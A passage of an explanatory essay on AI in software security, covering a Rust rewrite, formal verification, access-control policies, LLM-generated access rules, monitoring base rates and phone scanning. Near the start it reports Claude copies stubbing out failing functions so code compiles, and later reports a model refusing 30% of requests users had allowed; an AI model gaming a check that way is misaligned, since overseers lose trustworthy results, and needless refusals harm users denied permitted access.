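Despite the million checks, the new version broke 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed. For example, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of long file names that Bun could keep track of from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into the new limit. In another case, the old version ignored a stray byte at the end of a text file, while the Rust version stopped the program. Both behaviours are memory-safe, so the team could not choose between them on that basis. It restored the old one, in line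 with its plan to change Bun's behaviour as little as possible.

Rust's guarantee also has exceptions. Programmers can mark code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it themselves, and about 4% of the new Bun is marked this way. Most of these passages are single lines that deal with C or C++ libraries, which Rust cannot check.

Sumner also describes asking the copies of Claude to get every part of the program to compile. Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones, which the compiler accepts but which do nothing. Sumner treats this as a misreading of his instruction, and he stopped it by giving the reviewing copies a new rule. Getting a program to compile is about as neutral as a goal can be, and a machine can check it in minutes, yet it was not what Sumner wanted. Even when a task's specification is neutral, the AI still needs to pursue the purpose behind it.

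### Proof and its assumptions

Formal verification can show much more than memory safety. The specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do, and a separate program checks every step of the proof that the code meets it. This checker can confirm the programs that come with a valid proof and send the rest back for more work. It doesn't need to decide every case, so verification is possible even though, as computer scientists have known since the 1930s, no program can correctly decide how every other program will behave.

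The best-known success in software verification is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein at NICTA, an Australian research institute, published a machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C meet its specification, so those lines contain no buffer overflows. The proof took about twenty person-years, including work on the tools, which is why Carlsmith's hope for verified software depends on AI greatly reducing the labour required.

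The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the hardware worked as documented, and that about 600 lines of low-level code and the start-up code were correct. Researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by checking the translated code as well. A network card or disk that can write directly to memory can still bypass the kernel unless something restricts it. The proof also doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing, as when an attacker learns something about a password from how long the machine takes to reject a guess.

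These are technical limits, and better engineering can reduce them. A proof's value also depends on whether its specification describes the right behavior. Suppose the hospital specifies that its server must answer any request of up to 64 bytes and reject the rest. An AI could prove that the server meets this specification even though staff could not look up a patient with a long Hindi name. With seL4, the people who build a system decide which programs may access which data, and the kernel enforces their decision, even if they let the billing program read psychiatric notes.

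A proof therefore removes many doubts about whether the AI did the job it was given, but it doesn't show whether the hospital should have given it that job. People are also less likely to question a specification once they hear that someone has proved the software correct.

### When people disagree about the flaw

The competition and *PatchBench* both give an incomplete picture of security work because they can't show how often people disagree about whether something needs fixing. DARPA's organisers planted most of the flaws they scored, and Shen and colleagues built *PatchBench* from flaws that developers had already fixed, so the flaws in both were beyond dispute.

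Some of the planted flaws were backdoors, hidden ways into a program. Nobody in the competition wanted to keep them, and the correct patch deleted them. But the company that supplied the hospital's server may have built in a hidden login so that its engineers can fix faults at night. The hospital's IT head and the supplier may disagree about whether this login is a dangerous flaw or part of the service, and the AI can't settle that by reading the code.

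Even fixing the 64-byte buffer can cause a dispute. Suppose a blood-testing machine in the laboratory has always sent 70-byte requests. The last six bytes overwrite unused memory, so the overflow has done no harm in years of use. If the AI's patch rejects every request longer than 64 bytes, the wards stop receiving the machine's results.

Tests like those Shen and colleagues used might not catch this. They compare the patched program's output with the reference repair's only on inputs that crash neither the original program nor the reference repair. The laboratory's 70-byte request would have set off the sanitizer in the original, so the tests would count it as an example of the flaw. On such inputs, the patched program may either reject the request or handle it, as long as it doesn't crash. This rule is sensible when attackers send the inputs, but it applies equally to requests from the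 laboratory's machine.

A larger buffer solves the problem with almost no drawbacks. It still needs a limit, or an attacker could send a request long enough to use up the server's memory, but a limit of 1,024 bytes would hardly inconvenience anyone. Many apparent conflicts of values in this kind of work probably disappear in the same way, when someone finds a better repair. To find one here, the AI needs to know who uses the server and how, which it can learn by studying a few weeks of ordinary requests or by asking the laboratory.

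According to Schneier, large organisations also delay updates because a patch may break a system they depend on. Waiting leaves the flaw open to attackers, while patching immediately could interrupt the hospital's blood results. If the IT head cannot say which risk the hospital would rather take, the AI needs someone else to decide. Deciding when to patch involves a moral trade-off, even though the overflow itself does not.

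Other behaviour is harder to call a mistake. Schneier expects attackers to turn increasingly to loopholes, which are things a system allows but its designers did not intend. Suppose the hospital's website is meant to show patients their test results only after a doctor has reviewed them, but patients discover they can see the results two days earlier by opening a link from an old email. No memory is corrupted, and patients see only their own results. Doctors may consider this a flaw, because someone could learn of a cancer diagnosis alone at midnight. Many patients would say the results are theirs and would be angry if the AI closed the loophole.

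Calling the early link a flaw implies that the hospital's intention counts for more than the patients' preference. The AI could still repair it with a few lines of code and a passing test. This repair can be specified as neutrally as the buffer repair, but the hospital and its patients may disagree about whether to make it. If the AI lists both repairs as "bugs fixed this week", its operator may never learn that one of them was a decision about patients' rights.

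Fixing a flaw can also disadvantage people outside the organisation who rely on it, some of them for good reasons. Police sometimes use an unfixed flaw to open a suspect's locked phone. Researchers may use one to find out what an app does with the data it collects, and some owners use flaws to get around a manufacturer's restrictions on their own devices.

The usual argument for fixing such flaws anyway is that the police cannot stop thieves and stalkers from using them too. Schneier mentions that major intelligence agencies look for "nobody but us" flaws, which they hope only they can exploit. As AI makes searching easier, that hope becomes less reliable, at least for flaws that are not very well hidden. Someone who cares a great deal about solving crimes could still think a particular flaw is worth leaving open for a while, and that would be a disagreement about values rather than a misunderstanding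 of the code.

This disagreement hardly matters for the hospital's buffer, because the police can ask a court for a patient's record, and nobody thinks the hospital should leave its server open to attackers to help them. It matters more when an AI repairs software that millions of people use, because the AI's operator then decides for many people who never chose that operator.

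## Access control and the question of who decides

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs can read, change or use which resources. An AI repairing software flaws has to make such decisions only occasionally, but access control consists entirely of them, and nearly every rule gives someone a power that someone else lacks. Step 3 of the argument, that hardening involves few contested value judgments, can hold in access control only if people agree on the rules or have settled them before the AI starts work.

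### The access matrix

Security engineers model access with a table, the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user or program that makes requests) and a column for each object (a file, a program or another resource). The cell for subject s and object o holds M(s, o), the set of actions that s may perform on o. The system then applies one test to every request:

allow(s, o, a) if and only if a is in M(s, o).

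For a patient named Anna Berg, a small part of the hospital's matrix might look like this:

| Subject | Anna's clinical record | Anna's invoices | Log of who opened what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's doctor | read, add | none | none |
| Ward nurse | read, add | none | none |
| Billing clerk | none | read, change | none |
| Anna | read | read | none |
| Head of IT | none | none | read |

*Access Control*, a textbook chapter by the security engineer Ross Anderson, explains why even the head of IT should only be able to read a system's log. An administrator who could alter the log might tamper with records unnoticed, and would also struggle to defend himself against a false accusation of tampering. On a traditional Unix system the administrator's account can do anything, so organisations usually send the log to a separate machine.

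Nobody fills in a large matrix by hand. A bank with 50,000 staff and 300 applications would need 15 million cells, so it sorts most of its staff into 40 or 50 roles, such as teller or loan officer, and gives permissions to the roles. People argue about the general rules, and software fills in the cells from them. The finished matrix shows that the billing clerk cannot open Anna's clinical record, but not why, or whether anyone decided it.

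### Whose worry the rules encode

*Security Policies*, by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, surveys the best-known sets of access rules, which support Lampson's point that different organisations need different kinds of security.

The most influential early set dates from 1973, when the US Air Force was worried about secret data on computers that many people shared. In the Bell-LaPadula model, every subject and object has a level, such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and two rules apply:

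- s may read o only if level(s) ≥ level(o).
- s may write to o only if level(o) ≥ level(s).

The read rule stops an official with Secret clearance from opening a Top Secret document. The write rule stops a program running at Secret from writing to anything lower, so information can only move upwards. This protects against malicious code. An enemy might hide code in a useful program so that, when someone with Secret clearance runs it, the code copies secrets into an Unclassified file for the enemy to collect. The full model also attaches topic labels to files, and a reader needs the matching labels as well as a high enough level.

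These rules would work badly in the hospital. Suppose psychiatric notes have level 2 and pharmacy orders have level 1. A doctor has to work at level 2 to read the notes, but she then cannot write a pharmacy order, because the rules forbid writing to a lower level. The hospital could exempt her as a "trusted subject", but it would have to exempt almost everyone who treats patients. Strict secrecy can also keep information from the people it is supposed to serve. Anderson and colleagues repeat a US senator's finding that President Truman never learned of the Venona decrypts, a set of decoded Soviet messages, because the Army regarded them as its own property.

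Banks worry about their own staff altering the accounts. The Clark-Wilson model of 1987 turns double-entry bookkeeping, which records every payment in two places so that the books must balance, into rules for computers. A clerk can change an account only by running approved procedures, such as a transfer, that keep the books in balance. Each permission is a triple (user, procedure, data). The bank arranges the triples so that, for example, the employee who orders goods is not the one who pays the invoice, which means most frauds need at least two people. Every procedure also adds an entry to a log that nobody can erase. The model protects a bank's owners well, but it does little for a customer who doesn't want a clerk to look at her balance, because its rules mainly restrict who can change an account.

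The British Medical Association (BMA), which represents doctors, had a different concern when it developed a policy for clinical records in a 1996 project that Anderson led. It wanted to enforce patient consent and to stop too many people from accessing very large patient databases. Under the policy, each record has a list of the people who may read it and add to it, and the system refuses everyone else. One clinician on the list is responsible for it, and only she can change it. She can add only other health professionals. She must tell the patient who is on the list and report every later addition. She also needs the patient's consent, except in an emergency or where the law makes an exception.

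The policy also covers copying. Information from record A may go into record B only if

list(B) ⊆ list(A),

since otherwise someone who could not open A might read its contents in B. If a proposed new reader already has access to a large number of records, the patient must receive a special warning. Under Bell-LaPadula a central authority decides who sees what, whereas the BMA's policy gives much of that decision to the person the information is about.

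### One record under three policies

The hospital has to choose a policy for Anna, who sees a psychiatrist for depression and is now on the orthopaedic ward with a broken leg. It is considering three:

- The head of IT sets each person's permissions.
- Access follows staff role, so doctors and nurses can open the records of every patient on their ward.
- Each record lists its clinicians, as in the BMA's policy, and Anna hears about every change.

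At three in the morning, a nurse from another ward is covering a shift and wants to check Anna's medicines before giving her a painkiller. If the head of IT sets permissions, she can check them only if he planned for this situation or someone wakes him. If access follows role, she can check them if the software has her new ward on record. According to *Access Control*, early hospital systems of this kind had to consult the staff and patient databases for every access decision, which made them less reliable because a fault in either database could affect care. If the record has its own list of who may open it, the nurse needs the responsible doctor to add her or has to use the emergency exception, and Anna will be told afterwards.

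Another nurse on Anna's ward is also her neighbour and is curious about her psychiatric notes. The role policy lets the nurse read them. The list policy doesn't, because the BMA's model treats information with different readers as separate records, so the psychiatric notes have a shorter list of readers than the notes about Anna's leg. Under the head of IT's permissions, the result depends on whether he thought of this problem.

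The hospital's director then asks for the names of all patients with depression to plan a new clinic. Under the role policy, the head of IT could give her access in minutes by creating a new role for her. Under the list policy, she couldn't join the lists because she isn't a clinician, so she would have to ask each responsible doctor for figures without names. Patients who value their privacy would be glad of this, but those waiting for the clinic might not be.

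| Policy | Who decides | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head of IT sets permissions | Management, through the IT department | Managers, who can change access quickly | Patients, who have no say, and night staff with unexpected needs |
| Access follows role | Whoever defines the roles | Ward staff, who rarely have to ask | Patients who have a reason to avoid someone on the ward |
| Each record lists its clinicians | The responsible clinician, with the patient's consent | Patients who want privacy | Covering staff and planners, who wait, and doctors, who maintain the lists |

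An AI could enforce any of these policies and prove that its code does so without error, but under the role policy the neighbour would still be reading the psychiatric notes. A proof of correctness doesn't show which policy to adopt, because that depends on how much privacy matters compared with speed, and on whose opinion about that should count. The choice is therefore not neutral in agreement or in effect, even though each policy is neutral in specification.

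### Separating policy from mechanism

A defender of the argument can reply that nobody is asking the AI to choose the policy. An old principle of system design separates a policy from the mechanism that enforces it. In 1975 the designers of Hydra, an experimental operating system at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the core of an operating system should supply general mechanisms and leave most decisions about their use to programs outside it. At the hospital, managers, clinicians and patients would agree on the policy, and the AI would build the mechanism that enforces it.

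Enforcement seems to be the easier half. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) used a language model to help turn written rules into formal ones, then loaded those into the Policy Machine, an enforcement tool from the American standards institute NIST. It made the expected decision on all 390 requests they sent. This shows that the tool enforced the formal rules, but a formal rule can still misstate the written rule it came from.

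The separation was incomplete even in Hydra. The core made short-term decisions about which program to run next, for speed, and outside programs could only adjust its settings. Whoever wrote the core therefore limited the policies that others could choose.

Defaults cause a similar problem in access control, because the system has to respond to every request, including ones nobody anticipated. In Rego, a widely used language for access rules, a policy without an explicit default returns "undefined" when no rule matches. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) warn that this can silently grant access, depending on how the receiving program handles the result. Early versions of Android made users accept every permission an app requested or do without the app. Most people accepted, and *Access Control* reports that even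 torch apps requested access to users' address books, which the apps' makers could sell. Later versions ask for each permission when an app first tries to use it.

A mechanism may also be unable to express the policy that people chose. The Policy Machine cannot check conditions such as "until registration closes". When Habib and colleagues translated their rules directly, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) applied at all times and so gave more access than the written policy. They also made a strict version, which refuses those permissions until another program has checked the condition, and they recommend it for real use. If people at the hospital had carefully agreed that a nurse may open any record in an emergency, the direct translation would let nurses open any record at any time, and the strict version would refuse them even in an emergency until someone built the missing check.

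Some policies change because another form is easier to run. The BMA's policy called for an access list for each record, but Anderson and colleagues found that the most natural form in a hospital was a general rule. The rule lets a nurse read and add to the records of all patients who have been on her ward in the previous 90 days. This saves doctors a lot of work, but Anna's neighbour could keep her access for three months after Anna goes home. Roles and central directories let a small team manage thousands of accounts, while lists that depend on consent need thousands of separate decisions. An engineer who looks for the mechanism that takes the least work to run will therefore often end up favouring central administrators, as Winner and Rogaway would expect.

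The AI can do all this without judging policies, but it must tell the hospital, in terms the staff can understand, where the mechanism departs from the policy. Staff can object if the AI writes, "The system cannot check for emergencies, so I have blocked this permission," but not if it only logs that 715 permissions loaded successfully.

### Owners and partners as attackers

The reply from policy and mechanism also depends on the right people setting the policy. In the early days of computing, anyone with physical access to a machine controlled everything on it. That changed in the early 2000s, when Microsoft and Intel led an effort to add a tamper-resistant chip to personal computers, known as trusted computing. As the computer starts, the chip takes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. The next piece unlocks only if all the fingerprints so far are correct, so an altered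 operating system cannot finish starting.

From 2006, Microsoft used this technology to stop malicious software that survives a restart, which helps the computer's owner. But the project had begun as a way to support copy protection for music and films. *Access Control* compares stopping a subscriber from sharing a song to stopping an official with Top Secret clearance from sharing an intelligence report with a colleague who has only Secret clearance. In the threat model for copy protection, the attacker is the customer who bought the computer. The chapter concludes that the "real supervisor" of such a machine is the company that makes its operating system. Apple's rule that iPhones run only software it has approved similarly serves two purposes, letting the company screen apps for malicious code and take a share of their revenue.

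Suppose the hospital's blood-testing machine accepts only software that its manufacturer has approved. This keeps out ransomware, but it also prevents the hospital's technician from fixing the machine after the manufacturer stops supporting it. Policy and mechanism are separate here, since the manufacturer can change its list of approved software without changing the chip that enforces it, but the hospital has no say in the policy. An intent-aligned AI would build this restriction if it worked for the manufacturer, and might look for a way around it if it worked for the hospital.

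Partner abuse is hard for access control because the attacker may be an authorised user. Suppose Anna's husband set up her phone and knows her password for the hospital's website. He can read that she told a doctor about an injury he caused. Each request comes from Anna's account, and M(Anna, record) includes "read", so the system allows it. The BMA's notices might make things worse, because if a specialist in domestic violence joins Anna's list of clinicians, the message announcing it arrives on a phone her husband checks.

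A threat model that covers only strangers and dishonest staff omits an abusive husband who uses Anna's account. An AI might notice that two phones are using the account, but it would see the same pattern if a devoted husband were managing appointments for a wife with dementia. Blocking the devoted husband could interrupt his wife's care, and suddenly blocking the abusive one could put Anna in danger. The AI may not be able to tell the two apart from login data. A nurse who speaks to Anna alone has a much better chance of finding out, provided the AI knows not to ask by messaging the account, because her husband could read the message.

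### Language models that write the rules

Many organisations write their access rules in ordinary prose, and several research groups have tried using language models to turn these rules into code. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models produced valid policies efficiently and did well on simple specifications, but needed well-structured prompts to be precise.

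Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy had Anthropic's model Claude turn 372 written rules into code using two methods. The first was a single prompt asking for the code. The second was a longer process that identified who may do what to which resource, checked the result against a list of terms the organisation uses, and then tested and repaired the code. They counted a rule as correct only if its code compiled and passed a style check and two kinds of test. The single prompt got 15.3% of the rules right, and the longer process got 50.3%.

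Most of that gap arises because the single prompt produced code for only 77 of the 372 rules. On those 77, its success rate was 74.0%, and the longer process's was 90.9%. The longer process also builds its tests from its own interpretation of each rule, so a misinterpretation could affect both the code and the tests.

The individual mistakes matter more than the averages. A model may turn "the assigned nurse" into a condition that any nurse meets, or drop the words "their own" from a rule about patients' records. The code still compiles, and the error can go unnoticed because people rarely report having too much access. Five of the 77 rules limited people to things that belonged to them. With a single prompt, the model left that limit out of three of the five, while with the longer process it kept the limit in all of them. Five rules are too few to establish how often the error occurs, but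 they show how a model can change a policy without anyone deciding to.

Habib and colleagues report more encouraging results. They used a model that runs on a single local server to translate 714 sentences, 585 of them from descriptions of a health-record system. The researchers marked the results themselves, with help from a language model and without seeing which system had produced each one. They judged the output faithful for 95.7% of the sentences, but free of even minor problems for only 77.0%. The system then wrote each rule back in plain English and used a model to check whether the original sentence stated it. This check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors. A hospital could probably manage that much reviewing, but five mistranslated sentences would still get through.

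Other projects have no written rules to translate. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer access rules for 228 public software projects from the code, comments and documentation. Different models wrote test requests from the same evidence, and the inferred rules gave the expected answer in 76.3% to 99.6% of the tests, depending on the policy language and the models. People who reviewed 390 of the tests judged 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct. The developers' own policies were a poor standard of comparison because 40.6% to 55.7% of them failed the official checking tools, some only because a configuration file was missing.

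In one project, a photo-sharing app, the developers had written a rule that let a single user, JoePublic, view a particular album. The models, which did not see the developers' rules or that name, wrote a rule that let any signed-in user view the album. Their version passed all 16 tests. Mostofa and colleagues consider it a sensible generalisation that reaches the people the original rule was meant for, and they may be right, because the album was called DoePublicPhotos. In the hospital, the same step would turn "Dr Lund may read Anna's psychiatric notes" into "any doctor may read Anna's psychiatric notes".

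The models were also instructed to follow the code whenever it conflicted with the documentation. This is reasonable for recovering how a program works. But if the hospital's handbook forbids clerks to read clinical notes and an old bug lets them, an AI with that instruction would write a new policy that allows clerks to read the notes.

### Language models that decide

A model can also judge each request as it arrives. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested this on phone apps' requests for access to, for example, the camera or the user's location. Each of 307 phone users in Britain and the United States wrote a short statement about privacy and then decided on a series of requests, which gave the researchers 14,682 decisions to compare with the models'.

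Without users' written statements, six models agreed with the majority of users on 75% to 86% of the requests. Agreement with individuals was lower. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 66.5% of individual decisions, and 70.4% once it had read the user's statement. The personalised model matched one person's decisions every time but another's only 22% of the time. Some people contradicted their own statements, for example by describing themselves as permissive and then refusing most requests. Newer models might do better overall, but when a person's statement and behaviour conflict, no model can follow both.

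It is also unclear which of the two a model should follow. Users granted 45% of the test requests that were unrelated to what they were doing or had no apparent benefit. After making their decisions, participants read the model's reasons in a sample of cases. Where they had disagreed with the model about whether to allow a request, they accepted its decision 49% of the time. They did so more often when the model had been stricter than they were (60%) than when it had been more lenient (27%). Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell whether the model was correct in these cases or only persuasive. An AI that explains its recommendation while asking for permission could therefore influence the user preference it is trying to learn.

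The researchers also tried letting GPT-4o decide only when it was confident and passing the other requests to the user. With the strictest setting for granting access, it handled 64.3% of requests and never allowed anything that the user had refused. But the study's other figures imply that GPT-4o refused about 64% of all requests in any case, so almost everything it decided alone under this setting must have been a refusal. In 30% of its decisions, it refused something that the user had allowed. Such a refusal might stop a phone's map from finding the user's location or, on a hospital ward, stop a nurse from seeing a patient's allergy.

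### When no rule covers the case

When a request falls outside the rules, an AI can ask someone, refuse, or guess what the responsible person would want. Let p be the probability that this person would allow the request, G the harm of wrongly granting it, and R the harm of wrongly refusing it. Granting has an expected harm of (1 − p)G and refusing has an expected harm of pR, so granting is the better guess when

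p > G / (G + R).

If exposing Anna's psychiatric notes would be nine times as bad as delaying a nurse, the AI should grant access only when the probability that the request is legitimate is above 0.9. If the delay would be nine times as bad, a probability above 0.1 is enough. The AI may be able to estimate this probability from earlier decisions, but how bad each mistake is depends on what people value. Any confidence setting, such as the ones Groschupp and colleagues tried, implies a judgment about how much worse one mistake is than the other, even if nobody has discussed it. The hospital should make that judgment before it starts using the AI.

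Asking is better than guessing when waiting would do less harm than the expected harm of either guess. This is usually true in access control, because most requests can wait a few minutes and a disclosure is hard to undo. The nurse who wants to give Anna a painkiller can phone the doctor on call. If Anna is unconscious and the nurse has to check for allergies, waiting may be dangerous, so the AI should open the relevant part of the record under the emergency exception, then tell the responsible doctor and Anna what it did. The AI is guessing whether an emergency exists, but people have already decided what should happen if one does. If there is no emergency and nobody is available to answer, the AI should refuse and pass the question on, so that the refusal doesn't become permanent through neglect.

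The AI also has to know whom to ask. Under the BMA's policy, the head of IT has no authority to add a nurse to Anna's list, even though he gives the AI its daily instructions. Many organisations have never settled who decides. Anderson and colleagues mock an imaginary company whose policy limits data to staff with a "need-to-know" without explaining who determines that need, or how. An AI given such a policy should ask management to name someone to decide before it starts enforcing anything. It should also apply each answer only to the case it asked about. If the doctor on call lets one covering nurse see Anna's medicines, that doesn't give every covering nurse the same access next week.

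This helps only if the AI detects that a case falls outside the rules. A model that reads "the assigned nurse" as "any nurse" will not refer the case to anyone, because under that reading the rule already covers it.

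## Monitoring and surveillance in the name of security

Access rules cannot stop people from misusing access they legitimately have. The nurse who lives next door to Anna Berg is allowed to open records on her own ward. Nor can the rules stop a thief who logs in with a doctor's password, because the server cannot tell the two apart. To catch either the nurse or the thief, the hospital has to watch what people do after they log in. Without any monitoring, it may never learn that someone has stolen its records. But almost everyone it watches is innocent, so step 3 of the argument, which claims that hardening involves few contested value judgments, is harder to defend for monitoring than for fixing a buffer overflow.

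### From the log to the investigation

Engineers use intrusion detection to find outsiders who have broken in, and insider-threat detection to find staff who abuse their access. In both, software usually collects logs, models normal behaviour, scores each departure from it, and raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. Someone then investigates, and each of these steps includes a choice about people.

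*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces the idea to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson (not the Ross Anderson who led the BMA project). The report dealt partly with "masqueraders", people who use someone else's account. A masquerader adds activity to the account, so Anderson suggested looking for use at odd hours, unusually frequent use, unusually large amounts of data and unusual patterns of access.

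The hospital first has to decide what to log. A list of who opened which record, when and on which computer is enough to find the nosy neighbour. Logging emails, web searches and door badges too might catch more thieves, but it would also show management who is looking for another job or talking to a union. Even the short list is sensitive, because an entry showing that a psychiatrist opened Anna's record reveals that she is seeing one.

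The next choice is whose behaviour counts as normal. A simple detector might count the records a nurse opens in a shift, x, and compare that number with the average μ and the standard deviation σ (the typical spread) of a group of colleagues:

z = (x − μ) / σ.

Suppose a nurse who is covering for a colleague opens 50 records. If the detector compares her with orthopaedic nurses, who average 30 with a standard deviation of 5, she is 4 standard deviations above the mean, which is very unusual. If it compares her with emergency nurses, who average 55 with a standard deviation of 10, she is half a standard deviation below the mean and nobody notices her. Agency staff, night workers and people back from long leave may not resemble any group, so they attract suspicion without doing anything wrong. The model also learns from past behaviour, so if half the ward used to look up local celebrities,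 it will treat that as normal.

Someone also has to decide which departures matter. Axelsson contrasts anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual as suspect, with policy detection, in which people decide in advance what behaviour is undesirable. Anomaly detection would probably miss Anna's neighbour, because opening one extra record is not unusual. A rule that flags staff who open the record of someone on their own street would catch her, but the security system would need everyone's home address, and in a small town the rule might flag half the staff. Some unusual behaviour is also ambiguous. A clerk who copies 200 invoices may be stealing them or collecting evidence that the hospital overcharges its patients.

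Finally, the hospital has to decide who reads the alerts. A ward manager who reads them might learn that a nurse on the ward keeps opening her own cancer record. A security officer in another building would have less use for that information. The hospital also has to decide when to tell suspects and whether they can explain themselves before it suspends them. Flechais and Chalhoub list monitoring people, reviewing sensitive information and helping to prosecute insiders among the powers of security staff, and say that clear ethical oversight of these powers is far from common.

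### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose people open records on the hospital's server 1,000,000 times a day, and 20 of these accesses are malicious. The detector raises an alert for 99% of malicious accesses and 0.1% of innocent ones. Despite these low error rates, only about 2% of its alerts are correct.

Of the 20 malicious accesses, it catches 19.8 on average. Of the 999,980 innocent ones, it flags 0.1%, or about 1,000. The hospital therefore gets about 1,020 alerts a day, and about 20 of them are true.

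Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form. If M means that an access is malicious and A means that it triggers an alert, then

P(M | A) = P(M) P(A | M) / [P(M) P(A | M) + P(not M) P(A | not M)].

With the hospital's figures, this is

(0.00002 × 0.99) / (0.00002 × 0.99 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.019.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they ignore how rare the malicious cases are. The fallacy is also common in medicine. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

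Axelsson imagined a network with a few dozen users and two intrusions a day, using the same volume of records and the same 20 malicious ones. He admitted that he had assumed these figures because real ones were hard to find. He calculated that even a detector with a perfect detection rate would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be right. He doubted that any detector could keep false alarms that low while catching at least half of the intrusions. The arithmetic still holds, though detectors may have improved since 1999. He expected the problem to get worse as faster computers produced more log entries without a matching rise in attacks.

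The figures may look worse when the hospital counts people instead of accesses. If two staff members made all 20 malicious accesses, and the 1,000 false alerts fall on 400 others, only about 0.5% of the people under suspicion have done anything wrong.

False alarms harm security too, because staff who see dozens of them for every real one stop looking. Axelsson mentions old advice that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is in the daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It studies "waiting-time" policies for responding to signals. A hospital might, for instance, do nothing about a single odd access but look into a third one within a week.

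### Choosing the threshold

The hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more malicious accesses. In the table below, the low threshold uses the figures above, the high one uses a pair of rates that Axelsson considered, and the middle one uses figures invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Malicious accesses missed per day | False alerts per day | Alerts that are right |
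|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.01% | 2 | 100 | 15% |
| High | 70% | 0.001% | 6 | 10 | 58% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches four more malicious accesses a day and adds 90 false alerts, or about 22 for each extra catch. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches 1.8 more and adds 900 false alerts, or 500 for each. Whether the low threshold is worth using depends on what happens to the people it wrongly flags. Few people will mind if someone only checks the rota to see whether a nurse was on duty, but the low threshold would be hard to defend if each alert leads to an interview with the personnel department.

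The high threshold produces the fewest errors, 16 a day, but a detector that never raised an alert would make only 20, far fewer than the 102 at the middle threshold. Choosing a threshold by counting errors assumes that missing a theft is exactly as bad as suspecting an innocent nurse, and hardly anyone believes that. A patient whose former husband works in the billing office would probably choose a lower threshold than the nurses' union would.

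A better detector can catch more thieves with fewer false alarms, which reduces this disagreement but rarely removes it. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, calls a detector "accurate" if it finds every attack and "precise" if it never flags harmless behaviour, and notes that either is easy alone. A detector can find every attack by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

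An intent-aligned AI could run the detector well at any of these settings. But an order to "watch for snooping" is as vague as one to "tighten access", so the AI should show managers the likely numbers for each setting and ask which one they want. Other people may also deserve a say, because managers rarely become suspects.

### Scanning phones for illegal images

The hospital's detector watches a server that the hospital owns, whereas client-side scanning moves detection onto other people's phones and computers. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the company that carries it cannot search for illegal images on its servers. With client-side scanning, software on the phone checks each photo before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted, and can report a match.

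Apple announced a system of this kind in August 2021, to look for known images of child sexual abuse in photos that users backed up to iCloud, its online storage service. Such a system computes a perceptual hash of each photo, a short fingerprint that survives small changes such as resizing, and compares it with a list based on images that child-protection organisations have already identified. Apple also designed elaborate cryptography to keep all other photos private, and users could avoid the scan by not backing up their photos. Apple later dropped the plan. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) links to Tsai's December 2022 post about that decision.

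Fourteen prominent security researchers, including Ross Anderson and Schneier, opposed client-side scanning altogether. They did so even though comparing fingerprints is neutral in specification and almost everyone agrees that people who trade such images are in the wrong, which ought to make Buterin's question about who the attacker is easy to answer. Their paper, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), calls client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". Unlike antivirus software, which searches a device to protect its user, this software works against the user. The paper adds that knowledgeable criminals can evade it and that hostile states, criminals or a user's own partner might abuse it.

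Their main worry is that once the scanner is on every phone, only a policy decision keeps it to abuse images. The European Union had already discussed terrorism and organised crime as further targets, and copyright owners might sue to have their own material added. Users would struggle to check what the scanner was looking for.

Once the scanner exists, adding a fingerprint to its list takes far less work than building a scanner, and far fewer people need to know about it. A government that wanted to find everyone who had shared a banned cartoon could ask for the cartoon's fingerprint to be added. A supporter could reply that the scanner gives phone makers no new power, since they can already change what a phone does with any software update. That is partly right, but without the scanner they would have to build one first.

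Child-protection groups emphasise the harm that continues when companies do not look for abuse. According to Punto Informatico's *Deepfake AI e streaming di abusi sui minori diventano reati*, reports of child sexual abuse online rose from one million in 2010 to more than 23 million in 2025. The number of reports is not a count of crimes and depends partly on how hard companies search, but the problem is plainly enormous. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that identifies images of child sexual abuse, argued in November 2025 that the technology for matching known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy. It also reports that a coalition of children's rights advocates called for a permanent law that lets companies look for every form of abuse, including grooming, in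 which an adult approaches a child online for sex.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Matching could work well today, as the foundation says, and governments could still expand the list, as Abelson and colleagues argue. How well matching works is also weak evidence of how well a program can find new images or grooming. For those, the program has to judge what a picture shows or what an adult means by a message, and it will probably make more mistakes. A service that checked a billion photos a day and wrongly flagged only one in a million would still flag 1,000 innocent photos daily, some of them family pictures of children in the bath.

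### The European negotiations

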